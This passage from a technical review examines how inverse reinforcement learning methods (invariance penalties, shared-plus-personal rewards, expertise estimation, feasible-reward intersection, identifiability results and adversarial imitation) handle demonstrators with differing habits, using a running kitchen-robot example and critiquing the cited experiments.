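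Weighting A and B equally also produces a weight of zero, but only because 90% and 10% average to 50%. If we add a demonstrator C who goes left 90% of the time, like A, the balanced average rises to 63% and the weight becomes ln(0.633/0.367) = 0.55. Under the penalty, the condition for B still contradicts those for A and C unless w_d is zero. A finite λ shrinks the weight but doesn't make it zero. If both the log-likelihood and the penalty are averages over the three demonstrators, w_d is about 0.25 at λ = 1 and about 0.04 at λ = 10.

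Another alternative is worst-case training, which minimises the error in whichever setting has the largest error. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, this is equivalent to pooling the settings in different proportions. Worst-case training cannot remove a habit that all the demonstrators share to different degrees. If A goes left 90% of the time and B 60%, pooling their data equally gives going left a weight of 1.10, and worst-case training gives it 0.41, the weight that fits B. The invariance penalty still pushes the weight to zero, because the two rates differ.

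### The two algorithms

The first algorithm is for small problems in which a computer can list every state. It takes the demonstrations grouped by setting and repeats these steps until the reward stops changing:

1. Compute the gap between the setting's feature expectations and the model's.
2. Compute the gradient of the invariance penalty for that setting.
3. Add the two with the chosen weighting and use the sum to update the feature network.
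4. Find the best policy for the new reward by value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of the future reward from each state.

An appendix to the paper simplifies the second step by treating the gap C as constant with respect to the features, which gives an update proportional to ‖C‖²φ. This update shrinks all the network's outputs together, by more in settings that the model fits badly. Differentiating C as well would give an update that targets the states that the demonstrator and the model visit at different rates. If the experiments used the simplified formula, part of the effect they found may have come from shrinking all the outputs.

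The second algorithm is for robots with continuous movements, where Z cannot be computed by summing over all trajectories. It replaces the likelihood with a discriminator, a network trained to recognise demonstrations, as in adversarial IRL. In each round, the agent collects new trajectories with its current policy, and the discriminator learns to separate them from the demonstrations of one setting, subject to the penalty. The agent then improves its policy using the discriminator's output as the reward. It does this with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses past experience.

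The penalty is again a squared derivative with respect to a multiplier fixed at 1. Let f be the discriminator's raw output and D the probability of "demonstration" that it implies. For the usual classification loss, the derivative is, up to its sign,

Eₑ[(1 − D)f] − E_π[D·f],

where π is the agent's policy. It has the same form as the gap in average reward, except that steps the discriminator already classifies confidently and correctly count for little.

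(The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign inside expressions to be maximised. Read literally, this would reward disagreement between settings, so it is presumably a slip.)

### The gridworld test

Ovinnikov and colleagues first tried the tabular algorithm on a grid where an agent travels from the bottom left corner to the top right. Three groups of experts each took a different path. The groups supplied 40, 10 and 1 trajectories according to the paper's text, but 400, 25 and 3 according to the figure caption, so the largest group made up either 78% or 93% of the data.

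Without the penalty, the learned reward concentrated on the demonstrated paths, and an ordinary penalty on large weights did not prevent this. With the invariance penalty, the reward rose more smoothly towards the goal, and a strength of 0.05 worked better than 0.01. The evidence is a set of pictures of the learned rewards, with no scores for the resulting policies. The experiment also lacks a comparison with weighting the groups equally, which might have helped on its own because the groups were so unequal.

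A further gridworld test in the appendix partly fills this gap. It used five groups of 50 trajectories, all crossing the grid from left to right. Because the groups were the same size, giving them equal weight would have changed nothing. Plain maximum-entropy IRL again fitted the individual paths. A Lipschitz penalty, which stops the reward from changing too sharply between similar states, gave a simpler reward but lost the general increase towards the right. The invariance penalty recovered this increase. The test demonstrates the idea better, although it also relies on pictures.

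### Simulated robots with altered bodies

Ovinnikov and colleagues tested the adversarial algorithm on five walking and running tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The demonstrations for each task were 10 trajectories from an already trained policy. After learning a reward, they randomly changed the robot's body mass and trained a policy from scratch for a million steps, using only the learned reward. They then scored this policy on the true reward, averaging over 10 attempts and five random seeds. The scores below are for the algorithm with adversarial IRL (AIRL) as the underlying method.

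| Task | No penalty | Lipschitz penalty | Invariance penalty | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 | 3,168 |
| Walker2d | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 | 3,565 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 | 3,120 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 | 4,341 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 | 4,774 |

The invariance penalty beat using no penalty on every task. But on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah, the Lipschitz penalty produced most or all of the improvement, and it doesn't use information about who gave which demonstration. The rewards learned without a penalty must therefore have failed on those tasks mainly for some reason other than differences between demonstrators. On Ant, the invariance penalty's advantage over the Lipschitz penalty is smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations (935 and 1,583). Humanoid is the only task in this table where that advantage is large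 and clear.

The invariance penalty did better across the wider set of results. Ovinnikov and colleagues repeated the test with altered joint ranges, motor ranges and friction, and with two other adversarial methods. The invariance penalty scored higher than the Lipschitz penalty in 57 of the 60 combinations of task, alteration and method. It also helped in a separate lunar landing task with altered gravity and wind.

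Tuning may account for some of this advantage. They tried four non-zero strengths of the invariance penalty, from 0.1 to 100, but only two of the Lipschitz penalty, and chose the strengths separately for each environment. With scores this noisy, the best of four tends to look better than the best of two. They also say they kept the strengths that performed best, as measured by the true reward, which somebody learning a reward from demonstrations would not have. They say the method's main limitation is that it has no automatic way to choose the strength.

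A more basic problem is that the demonstrators in these tests had no differing habits for the penalty to remove. To make the demonstrations diverse, Ovinnikov and colleagues added random noise to the trained policy's actions, with a 30% chance at each step. They don't describe giving any group of demonstrations a different kind of noise. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that random subsets of one dataset are not diverse settings, because they follow the same distribution. If the ten trajectories differed only by chance, the penalty was removing chance differences, which can be useful with so little data but is not the same as ignoring A's preference for the left.

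The penalty also made no significant difference to policies that learned alongside the discriminator in the unaltered simulator. It helped only when a new policy learned from the finished reward under changed dynamics. This fits the cup example, where the weight on the left side did no harm as long as the robot imitated its teachers in the same kitchen.

An earlier paper, *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023), found otherwise when it applied the same penalty to the discriminator and tested the policies without changing the dynamics. The penalised version had the higher average in all 16 comparisons, which covered four MuJoCo tasks, two adversarial methods and two policy-learning algorithms. With one combination of method and algorithm, the average on Ant rose from 2,163 to 4,291. The two papers differ in several details of their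 training, and neither explains why their results disagree.

The earlier paper also contains the adversarial test closest to the cup example. An agent had to reach a target on a plane, and each expert first passed through an intermediate point, a distractor that varied between experts. The results are mixed, although Ovinnikov and Buhmann describe the penalty's effect as consistently positive. Their table compares four penalty strengths with no penalty under eight training arrangements, and the penalised version has the better average in 16 of the 32 comparisons. In one arrangement all four strengths helped, and in another all four hurt.

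### How many demonstrators the penalty needs

Two demonstrators were enough to remove one distractor. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) derives the general requirement for linear classifiers with unlimited data. If there are more settings than irrelevant features that vary between them, IRM finds the predictor that ignores those features. Otherwise, the best solution to the IRM objective uses some of those features and has a lower training error than the predictor that ignores them.

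The subtraction in the cup example gives the same threshold. Suppose E demonstrators are equally good at the goal and differ on k distractors. Subtracting A's condition from each of the others leaves E − 1 linear equations in the k distractor weights. These equations force all the weights to zero only if k of them are independent, so E must be greater than k.

With too few demonstrators, distractors can offset one another. Suppose A still goes left 90% of the time and B 10%, but A uses the right hand half the time and B uses it 90% of the time. Give going left a weight of 0.33 and using the right hand a weight of 0.66. A then earns 0.33 × 0.9 + 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.63, B earns 0.33 × 0.1 + 0.66 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the fitted model's average is also 0.63. The penalty is therefore zero, even though neither feature has anything to do with the goal. This reward also makes both demonstrators' behaviour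 more probable than the clean reward does, so it scores better in training at any penalty strength. Adding a third demonstrator who goes left half the time and uses the right hand half the time would make the penalty positive, because that person earns only 0.50.

This requirement is much stricter than the one for simple agreement. With 100 independent coin-toss features, 12 demonstrators were enough to keep the expected number of false agreements below 0.05. The penalty would need 101 demonstrators to guarantee removing 100 distractors, because it checks only each demonstrator's total reward, whereas a test of agreement checks each feature separately. In the MuJoCo tests, even if each of the 10 trajectories had come from a different person, the guarantee would have covered at most nine distractors, and HalfCheetah's state alone has 17 numbers.

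Arjovsky and colleagues were more hopeful about how few settings are needed. Their theorem also requires many, but they report that two were often enough in experiments. They suggest that in some problems only the causal features can match across even two settings. That may be true of some rewards, but nobody can check it from the demonstrations alone.

The penalty can also fail when the predictor is nonlinear, as neural networks are. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a nonlinear predictor that ignores the irrelevant features on almost all the training data but uses them on unfamiliar inputs. Its penalty becomes exponentially small as the number of irrelevant features grows. On inputs far enough from the training data, it behaves like a predictor trained on pooled data, and it can be wrong more than 97% of the time if the irrelevant correlations are strongly reversed there. A reward network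 could likewise ignore the left side in every kitchen it was trained on and reward it in an unfamiliar one. The proof shows that such solutions exist and score almost perfectly on the objective, but not that training usually finds them.

### When the penalty makes things worse

More settings do not always solve the problem. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) studies a simple task in which a learner predicts a yes/no label from two clues. The task is based on an experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, and the clues stand for a handwritten digit's shape and colour.

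In the original experiment, the shape predicts the wrong label 25% of the time in every setting, while the colour does so 10% of the time in one training setting and 20% in the other. Pooled training relies on the colour, so when the test data reverse the colour and make it wrong 90% of the time, the pooled predictor is also wrong 90% of the time. IRM relies on the shape, so its error stays at 25%. IRMv1 finds the same solution if its penalty is strong enough.

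Kamath and colleagues then made the shape a better clue than the colour. The shape is now wrong 10% of the time, while the colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training setting and 25% in the other. In the test setting, the colour is again wrong 90% of the time.

| Method | Average squared-error loss in the test setting |
|---|---|
| IRM as originally defined | 0.18 |
| Pooled training | 0.28 |
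| IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty | 0.38 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.50 |

The practical penalty, IRMv1, does worse than no penalty. It makes the predictor rely more on colour, and a stronger penalty increases that reliance further. Adding any number of training settings in which the colour is wrong less than 28% of the time does not change the solution. IRMv1 fails because it tests only whether rescaling the whole prediction would help, and a predictor can pass that test in every setting while still using the colour. The damage was smaller when Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digit images, where IRMv1 and pooled training performed about equally badly.

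Something similar can happen in the kitchen if the demonstrators differ in skill. Suppose B reaches the cup in only 85% of attempts, compared with A's 95%, and the routes are as before. If A and B are weighted equally, the cup gets a weight of 2.20 and the left side correctly gets zero. The penalty, however, requires A and B to earn the same average reward, so 0.10·w_g + 0.80·w_d = 0 and w_d must be −w_g/8. The solution is w_g = 2.11 and w_d = −0.26. The learned reward now penalises the left side, a distractor, because A usually goes there and A's extra success has to be offset.

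Ovinnikov and colleagues assume that all experts perform the task near-optimally, which rules out large differences in skill. Small differences are harder to rule out, because equally skilled people can have different success rates in a small sample. B gave ten demonstrations, so one extra failure lowers B's measured success rate by ten percentage points.

With three or more demonstrators, such accidents can eliminate the reward. Suppose a third person goes left as often as A but reaches the cup in 90% of attempts. Comparing that person with A forces w_g to zero, and comparing A with B then forces w_d to zero, so only a reward of zero everywhere satisfies all three conditions. Kamath and colleagues found the same effect with three settings of the two-clue task. When they changed the error rates by half a percentage point or less to imitate sampling noise, "always predict zero" was the only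 solution under an unlimited penalty.

A moderate penalty avoids this collapse but leaves some of the distractor in place. Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose the penalty's strength. The problem is worse for reward learning than for classification, because a classifier's users can at least check its labels in a new setting.

### Later work

Ovinnikov and colleagues suggest replacing the linear penalty with one of the nonlinear versions that followed IRM. This would address the weakness that Kamath and colleagues identified, but the method would still need varied demonstrators. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey of methods for predicting the movements of road users and other agents, still lists IRM among the ways to filter out spurious information.

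Some related work is on language models, where a reward model learns from people's judgements of written answers instead of from demonstrations. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the factors that determine an answer's true reward from others such as its length and style. It also aims for a reward that does not respond to irrelevant factors, but does this by dividing up the model's internal representation.

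*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) specifies more directly what the model should ignore, by adding pairs of answers that differ only in irrelevant ways and labelling each pair a tie. Every version trained with such pairs was more robust than the version trained only on changes that matter. For the kitchen robot, this would mean showing it two routes to the cup and labelling them equally good. A and B don't need to disagree for this to work, but somebody has to construct the pair. The paper notes that changing an irrelevant attribute can also change a relevant one. For example, if the route round the right side also takes the robot past the sleeping cat, the two routes are not a fair comparison.

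## Splitting the reward into a shared part and a personal part

The invariance penalty drops whatever the demonstrators do differently. But A's preference for the left side is real information about A, and a robot that works for A might serve A better by keeping it. The alternative is to give each demonstrator i a reward with two parts,

Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢUᵢ,

where R₀ is the shared task reward, Uᵢ is a personal reward and αᵢ is a positive weight.

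We cannot determine the split between shared and personal rewards from demonstrations alone, because behaviour depends only on their sum. An algorithm could add any function to the shared reward, subtract it from every personal reward, and fit the data equally well. These methods therefore need an extra assumption, usually that the personal parts are small.

The split depends heavily on how the penalty measures the size of the personal parts. In the example of A, B and C, separate fits give the left side a weight of +2.20 for A and C and −2.20 for B. The weight on reaching the cup is the same for all three, so any sensible penalty puts all of it in the shared reward. The two common penalties split the left-side weight differently.

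| Penalty on the personal parts | Shared weight on the left side | Personal weight, A and C | Personal weight, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 0.73 (the mean) | +1.5 | −2.9 |
| Sum of absolute values | 2.20 (the median) | 0 | −4.4 |

Either way, going left is treated as part of the task because two of the three people prefer it. Under the absolute penalty, the whole habit is treated as part of the goal, and B appears to have an unusual aversion to the left. If nine out of ten people were right-handed and the weights were the same size, the mean would be 1.76 and the median would still be 2.20.

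These figures assume a penalty just strong enough to break ties between rewards that fit equally well. A stronger penalty shrinks the personal parts further but makes the fit worse. As the penalty grows, the personal parts approach zero and the shared weight approaches 0.55, the value from pooling the three demonstrators equally.

### Multi-strategy reward distillation

In *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020) turned the two-part reward into a training method for neural networks. They assume that every demonstrator cares more about completing the task than about style, as tennis players with different styles all want to win. The method also needs each demonstration to be labeled with its strategy.

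Their first design had a separate reward network for each strategy and a shared network that learned to imitate them all, a technique called distillation. Its drawback was that the strategy networks had to stay close to a shared network that had not yet learned anything. They therefore built the shared network into every strategy's reward, so that it learns directly from the discriminator's errors. The discriminator for strategy i is

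Dᵢ(s, a) = exp(Rᵢ(s, a)) / [exp(Rᵢ(s, a)) + πᵢ(a|s)],

where πᵢ is the policy that imitates that strategy. Training maximises

Σᵢ { E_demos[log Dᵢ] + E_πᵢ[log(1 − Dᵢ)] − αᵢ E‖Uᵢ(s, a)‖₂ }.

The first two terms come from ordinary adversarial IRL (AIRL), and the third keeps the personal rewards small. The training loop also follows AIRL, but it handles one strategy at a time. Each step updates the shared network together with that strategy's personal network, then improves the strategy's policy on the combined reward Rᵢ. The shared network is therefore updated for every strategy, and each personal network only for its own. Chen and colleagues mention that updating the shared network only after a full round of strategies can make training more stable.

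It is not clear which of the two penalties they used. The printed formula has an unsquared norm, and for a single number such as a reward that is the absolute value, which leads to the median. The text calls the term "L2-regularization", which normally means squares and leads to the mean. (The penalty applies to the network's outputs rather than to a weight. In the cup example this makes no difference under the maximum-entropy model if each personal reward may include a constant, since a constant has no effect on behaviour.)

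The choice between absolute values and squares also changes the effect of αᵢ. Chen and colleagues explain that a larger αᵢ gives the personal reward more influence and, to compensate, a heavier penalty. With absolute values, the two effects cancel because αᵢ|Uᵢ| is the size of the personal contribution αᵢUᵢ. With squares, a larger αᵢ lowers the penalty on a personal contribution of a given size.

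They tested the method on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum on a cart and moving a one-legged robot called Hopper forward. They measured success by generating trajectories of varying quality and correlating the learned task reward with the true one. The baseline, AIRL, learned a single reward from all the strategies together.

| Task | Strategies | Reward distillation | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
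| Inverted pendulum | 20 | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| Hopper | 2 | 0.943 | 0.89 |

The personal rewards also matched the demonstrators' true preferences fairly well. On the pendulum, their average correlation was 0.779, compared with 0.635 for AIRL trained on each strategy separately. The difference was only just significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.043). Sixteen of the 20 personal rewards were highest for their own strategy. One was higher when the pendulum leaned left and another when it leaned right, while the shared reward peaked near upright.

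The test favored the two-part model, though. Chen and colleagues created the demonstrators by training policies on the true reward plus a bonus for behaving differently from one another, so the data fitted the model by construction. The pendulum strategies included leans in both directions, which can offset each other in a way that a habit shared by most demonstrators can't. According to the figure's caption, they also rescaled the rewards to between 0 and 1 within each strategy. If the reported correlations use these rescaled rewards, they would hide any constant bonus that the shared reward gave to one strategy over another, which is the error in the cup example.

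In a third experiment, ten graduate students guided a robot arm through three table tennis strokes (push, slice and topspin), forehand and backhand. After 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot struck 83% of the balls, and with topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90%. The shared reward averaged 1.476 on the demonstrations and 1.284 on copies that the researchers had edited so that the ball was not returned. This difference is reasonable evidence that the shared reward depends on the outcome. The experiment is less informative about habits, because every student had to demonstrate every stroke and no stroke was in the majority.

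### Discovering strategies as demonstrations arrive

Labels are tedious to collect, and a household robot would probably receive demonstrations from one person at a time. *Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (Jayanthi, Chen and Gombolay, 2022) extends the method to unlabelled demonstrations that arrive in sequence. The algorithm first tries to reproduce each new demonstration with a mixture of its existing policies, which is a weighted average of their actions. It tests random sets of weights and keeps the set whose trajectories visit states most similar to those in the demonstration. If the match is close enough, it stores the weights. Otherwise, it trains a new policy and personal reward with AIRL, and adds them as a new strategy only if they match the demonstration better than the mixture did.

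The mixture weights also help train the personal rewards. If a demonstration is 30% strategy j, then under strategy j's personal reward it should be 0.3 times as probable as a pure demonstration of that strategy. In the maximum-entropy model, the exponential of its total personal reward should therefore be 0.3 times that of the pure demonstration, and an extra training term penalizes deviations from this ratio.

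Averaging actions will not suit every task. If one policy steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, the averaged action steers straight into it.

On the pendulum, the learned task reward had a correlation of 0.953 with the true reward, significantly higher than for AIRL or the 2020 method in the same test. On a lunar landing task, the correlation was 0.614, compared with 0.586 for the 2020 method and 0.502 for AIRL. The difference between 0.614 and 0.586 is statistically significant only because the test used 10,000 trajectories. The policies improved more clearly on the pendulum, where their average return was −38.5, compared with −166.4 for the 2020 method.

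In a larger test, Jayanthi and colleagues supplied 100 demonstrations, five from base policies and 95 from random mixtures of those five. The algorithm produced five strategies in one trial and nine in the other, and the task reward had an average correlation of 0.889. The data again suited the method because the five base policies came first and the rest were mixtures of the kind the algorithm is designed to find.

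The order of the demonstrations matters because the shared reward starts to form early. The algorithm waits until it has two strategies before training the shared reward, but Jayanthi and colleagues acknowledge that this reward may be biased if the first demonstrations are not diverse enough. If A and C both teach the robot before B does, going left may look like part of the task from the start.

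### When personal differences average out

The mean is a good estimate of the shared reward if personal tastes are equally likely to deviate from it in either direction. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) studied this case in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*. In their model, each teacher's weights are the true weights plus random noise drawn independently for each teacher, and each teacher acts optimally for their own weights.

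Their main result supports pooling demonstrations. With enough teachers and long enough trajectories, a learner that simply matches the teachers' average features, as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and maximum-entropy IRL do, earns nearly as much true reward as one that copies a randomly chosen teacher. Copying a random teacher is close to optimal on average if the noise is small, although the gap can grow in proportion to the number of features.

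Adding more teachers does not close that gap. Noothigattu and colleagues construct a problem in which no algorithm can beat the random teacher, even with unlimited data. A third of the teachers choose each of three options, one of which is truly the best. A different set of true weights would make another option the best but produce the same three-way split, so it is impossible to determine from the data which set is correct. They say the result surprised them because they had spent significant effort trying to prove the opposite.

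When the data do determine the best option, it may not be the most popular one. Another of their examples has two features, each with a true weight of 1. The compromise option scores 1 on both features and is worth 2. Each of the two extreme options scores 2 on a different feature and −δ on the other, so it is worth slightly less. Teachers whose noise favours either feature pick an extreme option, and for small δ only a few pick the compromise. Noothigattu and colleagues searched for the weights that best explained how often 500 teachers chose each option. The compromise became the most popular choice only at δ of about 1, but their method identified it as best in every run at much smaller values. The method works here because equal numbers of teachers at the two extremes imply balanced weights, which favour the compromise. However, it requires the shape of the noise to be known, and they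 demonstrated it only for problems with a single decision.

In the kitchen, suppose each person's weight on the left side is +2.20 or −2.20 with equal probability. The mean over n people then has a standard deviation of 2.20/√n, or 0.22 with 100 people, so the habit's effect on the shared reward shrinks as more people are added. The median doesn't improve, because with any odd number of people it is +2.20 or −2.20, depending on which group is larger. If 90% of people share the habit, neither the mean nor the median removes it, because the weights no longer average to zero.

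### Estimating each demonstrator's expertise

So far the demonstrators have differed in taste but not in skill. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, add skill to the model. Their method, IRLEED, describes demonstrator i as acting on the weights

uᵢ = βᵢ(θ + pᵢ),

where θ is the shared reward, pᵢ is that person's mistaken or personal departure from it, and βᵢ measures how precisely the person acts on their own reward. At βᵢ = 0 actions are random. Let Δᵢ be demonstrator i's feature averages minus the model's. Maximum likelihood then updates

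- the shared weights θ in the direction Σᵢ βᵢΔᵢ,
- the personal weights pᵢ in the direction βᵢΔᵢ,
- the precision βᵢ in proportion to (θ + pᵢ)·Δᵢ.

Precise demonstrators therefore have more influence on the shared reward. That makes sense if precision reflects skill, but a naive teacher who repeats the same detour every time is also precise.

The ambiguity is worse than in the two-part model. Only the product uᵢ affects behaviour, so doubling βᵢ and halving θ + pᵢ leaves behaviour unchanged. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true shared reward maximises the likelihood, but other rewards do too, and the paper gives no guarantee of recovering the true one. They also point out that the likelihood does not stop the model from setting the shared reward to zero and explaining each demonstrator's behaviour through their personal part alone. For neural networks, they add a squared penalty on the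 personal parts. In their gridworld experiment, they instead fitted the shared reward first and updated the other parameters only after it had converged. If the personal parts start at zero and the precisions are equal, that first stage would give the left side the pooled weight of 0.55.

The gridworld experiment covered 121 combinations of precision and accuracy, with five simulated demonstrators in each. On average, the learned policies scored 30.3% higher than those from maximum-entropy IRL, which can only match the average demonstrator. The gain was largest when demonstrators acted precisely on inaccurate rewards. The reward errors came from a normal distribution centred on zero, so the experiment tested the favourable case that Noothigattu and colleagues analysed.

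For harder tasks, Beliaev and Pedarsani built IRLEED on top of the imitation method IQ. On a lunar landing task with imprecise and inaccurate demonstrators, IRLEED's return was 1.28 times that of the best demonstrator, compared with 0.68 for IQ alone. On two Atari games, they combined data from a trained policy with recordings of human players, in which the screen colours and timing did not match the simulator. IRLEED scored 910 on Space Invaders and 9,336 on Qbert, against 755 and 8,182 for IQ. On Hopper, adding two weaker demonstrators to an expert still gave worse results than using the expert alone. Beliaev and Pedarsani did not check the learned rewards outside the gridworld, so it is unclear from these scores whether IRLEED put the right things in the shared part.

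### Intersecting the rewards that each demonstrator allows

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid estimating skill by asking for it. Somebody declares, for each demonstrator k, a limit εₖ on how far that person falls short of the best possible performance. A reward is feasible for demonstrator k if

(best achievable return under the reward) − (demonstrator k's return under it) ≤ εₖ.

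The method keeps only the rewards that are feasible for every demonstrator. When the problem's states can be listed, the feasibility conditions are linear, so standard software can solve them.

In the kitchen, the weight on the cup is fixed at 1 and w is the weight on the left side. All three demonstrators miss the cup 5% of the time and so lose 0.05. Suppose the declared limit on each demonstrator's total loss is 0.10. If w is positive, the best behaviour always goes left. A loses another 0.1w by going right one time in ten, so w can be at most 0.5. If w is negative, A loses another 0.9|w| by going left nine times in ten, so w can't be below −0.056. B's limits are the mirror image, from −0.5 to 0.056.

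| Demonstrators | Lowest feasible w | Highest feasible w |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | −0.056 | 0.5 |
| B alone | −0.5 | 0.056 |
| A and B | −0.056 | 0.056 |
| A, B and C | −0.056 | 0.056 |

C changes nothing, because C's limits are the same as A's. One person who goes right constrains the reward just as tightly whether two or two hundred others go left. This advantage over both the mean and the median comes from the declared limits. If everybody went left, w could still be as high as 0.5.

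The guarantees assume that the declared limits are correct, meaning that they do not rule out any of the rewards the learner is looking for. Under that assumption, adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the feasible set. It definitely shrinks if the newcomer spends enough time in unfamiliar situations. If the earlier demonstrators covered N combinations of state and action, and the newcomer spends a fraction m of the time outside them, a limit below m/N is sufficient. (This uses the paper's scale, on which rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all combinations.)

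Two further theorems bound the remaining error, which Kim and colleagues measure by how far the truly optimal behaviour can fall short of the best under any feasible reward. In the first, the error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small declared limit. The second applies even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that every seriously wrong reward violates at least one demonstrator's limit. This works when the demonstrators are each good at different things.

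A feasible set usually contains many rewards, including a constant one that makes all behaviour optimal. The method therefore picks the feasible reward that most separates the average demonstrator from a poor baseline policy. In the kitchen, this means the majority's choice of route affects the reward again. The three demonstrators go left 63% of the time on average, so with a baseline that chooses its route at random with equal odds, the method picks the highest feasible w. But that is now only 0.056, a small fraction of the weight on the cup.

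Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew only one shortcut, so adding demonstrators covered more shortcuts but did not improve the quality of individual demonstrators. The method's error fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. The error of maximum-entropy IRL fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because nearly all the data at any shortcut came from demonstrators who did not know about it.

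A small language model that learned to score solutions to arithmetic problems showed a similar pattern. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool, such as addition, and made dummy calls for the others. The trained model preferred the correct solution to a nearly correct one 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

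In these experiments the researchers knew what each demonstrator lacked, but in practice the limits may be unknown. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring validation performance. In the kitchen a limit of 0.04 would be too tight, since no reward with a weight of 1 on the cup could satisfy it. The limit must also refer to the shared goal, because B may judge B's own wishes perfectly and still fall short on the task.

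### When several experts determine the reward

Even if everyone had exactly the same reward, several demonstrators would not necessarily reveal it. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when they do. For an expert with policy π, the possible rewards are

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

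where v is any function of the state, T gives the transition probabilities, γ is the discount factor and λ sets how much the expert values randomness. This is the same freedom that let a reward mention the left side of the table without affecting behaviour.

A second expert with the same reward gives a second expression of this form, with its own function v₂. Setting the two expressions equal produces a system of linear equations. With |S| states, the system has 2|S| unknowns, which are the values of v₁ and v₂. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to the reward never changes the best policy. So the experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when 2|S| − 1 of the equations are independent, which a computer can check.

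If both experts work in the same environment with the same discount factor, any v₁ = v₂ satisfies the equations with zero on the right-hand side, and at least |S| degrees of freedom remain. Adding more experts under these conditions does not remove this ambiguity, but a difference in environment or discount factor can help. In a grid with 100 states, two experts were enough when the chance of a random move was 20% for one and 40% for the other. Two experts in the same grid with different discount factors were also enough.

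For some features, no number of experts can show whether they belong in the reward. Suppose a lamp over the table switches on and off by itself. A bonus for light doesn't change what anyone does, because nobody can influence the lamp, so no demonstration can show whether the reward includes that bonus. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any variable that depends only on its own past. The ambiguity is harmless while the lamp is out of reach, but a robot that could press the switch might act on a wrongly learned bonus.

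Often a learner only needs a reward that works in one new environment. Rolland and colleagues give a similar test that checks whether an expert in the new environment would add any independent information. In a grid with wind from four directions, the reward was never fully identifiable. But after four experts with different wind patterns, further experts added no new information, and the learned reward produced the right policy under a new wind pattern.

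Restricting the reward to known features helped more. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, two experts provided only 552 of the 799 independent equations needed to determine the reward. When the researchers specified that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the same two experts were enough to determine it exactly.

These results assume a single common reward, so they don't separate shared from personal parts. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two by assuming that the learner already knows the task reward. One person performs many tasks, and the unknown personal reward stays the same throughout. For a self-driving car, the task might be to park in a certain space, while the personal reward covers preferences such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

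If the learner can choose the tasks, it can measure the personal reward by binary search. Each task lets the person either stay in a state or leave for a reference state worth zero, and the learner adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. The personal reward plus this added amount must be at least zero if the person stays and at most zero if they leave. Each demonstration therefore halves the range of possible values for every state at once. If all the values lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find each one to within 0.01.

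If the learner cannot choose the tasks, it may never identify the personal reward, but it can still limit its mistakes. The algorithm by Amin and colleagues keeps a region of possible rewards and acts on the reward at its centre. Whenever the person finds the result clearly worse than their own choice, they demonstrate what they would have done, and the algorithm discards the half of the region that is inconsistent with the demonstration. The number of such mistakes grows at most in proportion to d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of features and ε is the tolerance.

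Both results assume the person acts optimally for the sum of the two rewards. If someone goes left out of habit in every task, the binary search will treat that habit as a preference and estimate its strength to two decimal places.

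## Learning rewards from images and video

Most of the methods described so far start from a list of features, such as reaching the cup or going left. Images don't come with such a list, so a network that learns from them has to learn the features too.

### Rewards from a discriminator

Adversarial IRL rewards the agent for behaviour that a discriminator misclassifies as a demonstration. It belongs to a family of methods that can also work from images. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis trace this family to generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a 2016 method.

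Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied how GAIL goes wrong when simulated robot arms learn from camera images. Let D(s) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that image s comes from a demonstration. The discriminator is trained to maximise

E_demos[log D(s)] + E_agent[log(1 − D(s))],

and the agent, the policy that is learning the task, receives the reward

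R(s) = −log(1 − D(s)).

This version works from images alone, without a record of the demonstrator's actions.

The best possible discriminator has D/(1 − D) equal to p_demo(s)/p_agent(s), the ratio of how often image s occurs in the demonstrations to how often it occurs in the agent's attempts. Substituting this into the reward gives

R(s) = log(1 + p_demo(s)/p_agent(s)).

So the reward depends on the agent's current behaviour as well as on the task, and it changes as the agent learns.

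Suppose the last image of each attempt shows whether the robot has the cup and whether a lamp is on. The demonstrators end with the cup 95% of the time, and the lamp is on in 90% of their recordings. While the agent practises, the lamp is on half the time, and the agent can't reach the switch. If the two features are independent, the ideal discriminator gives these rewards:

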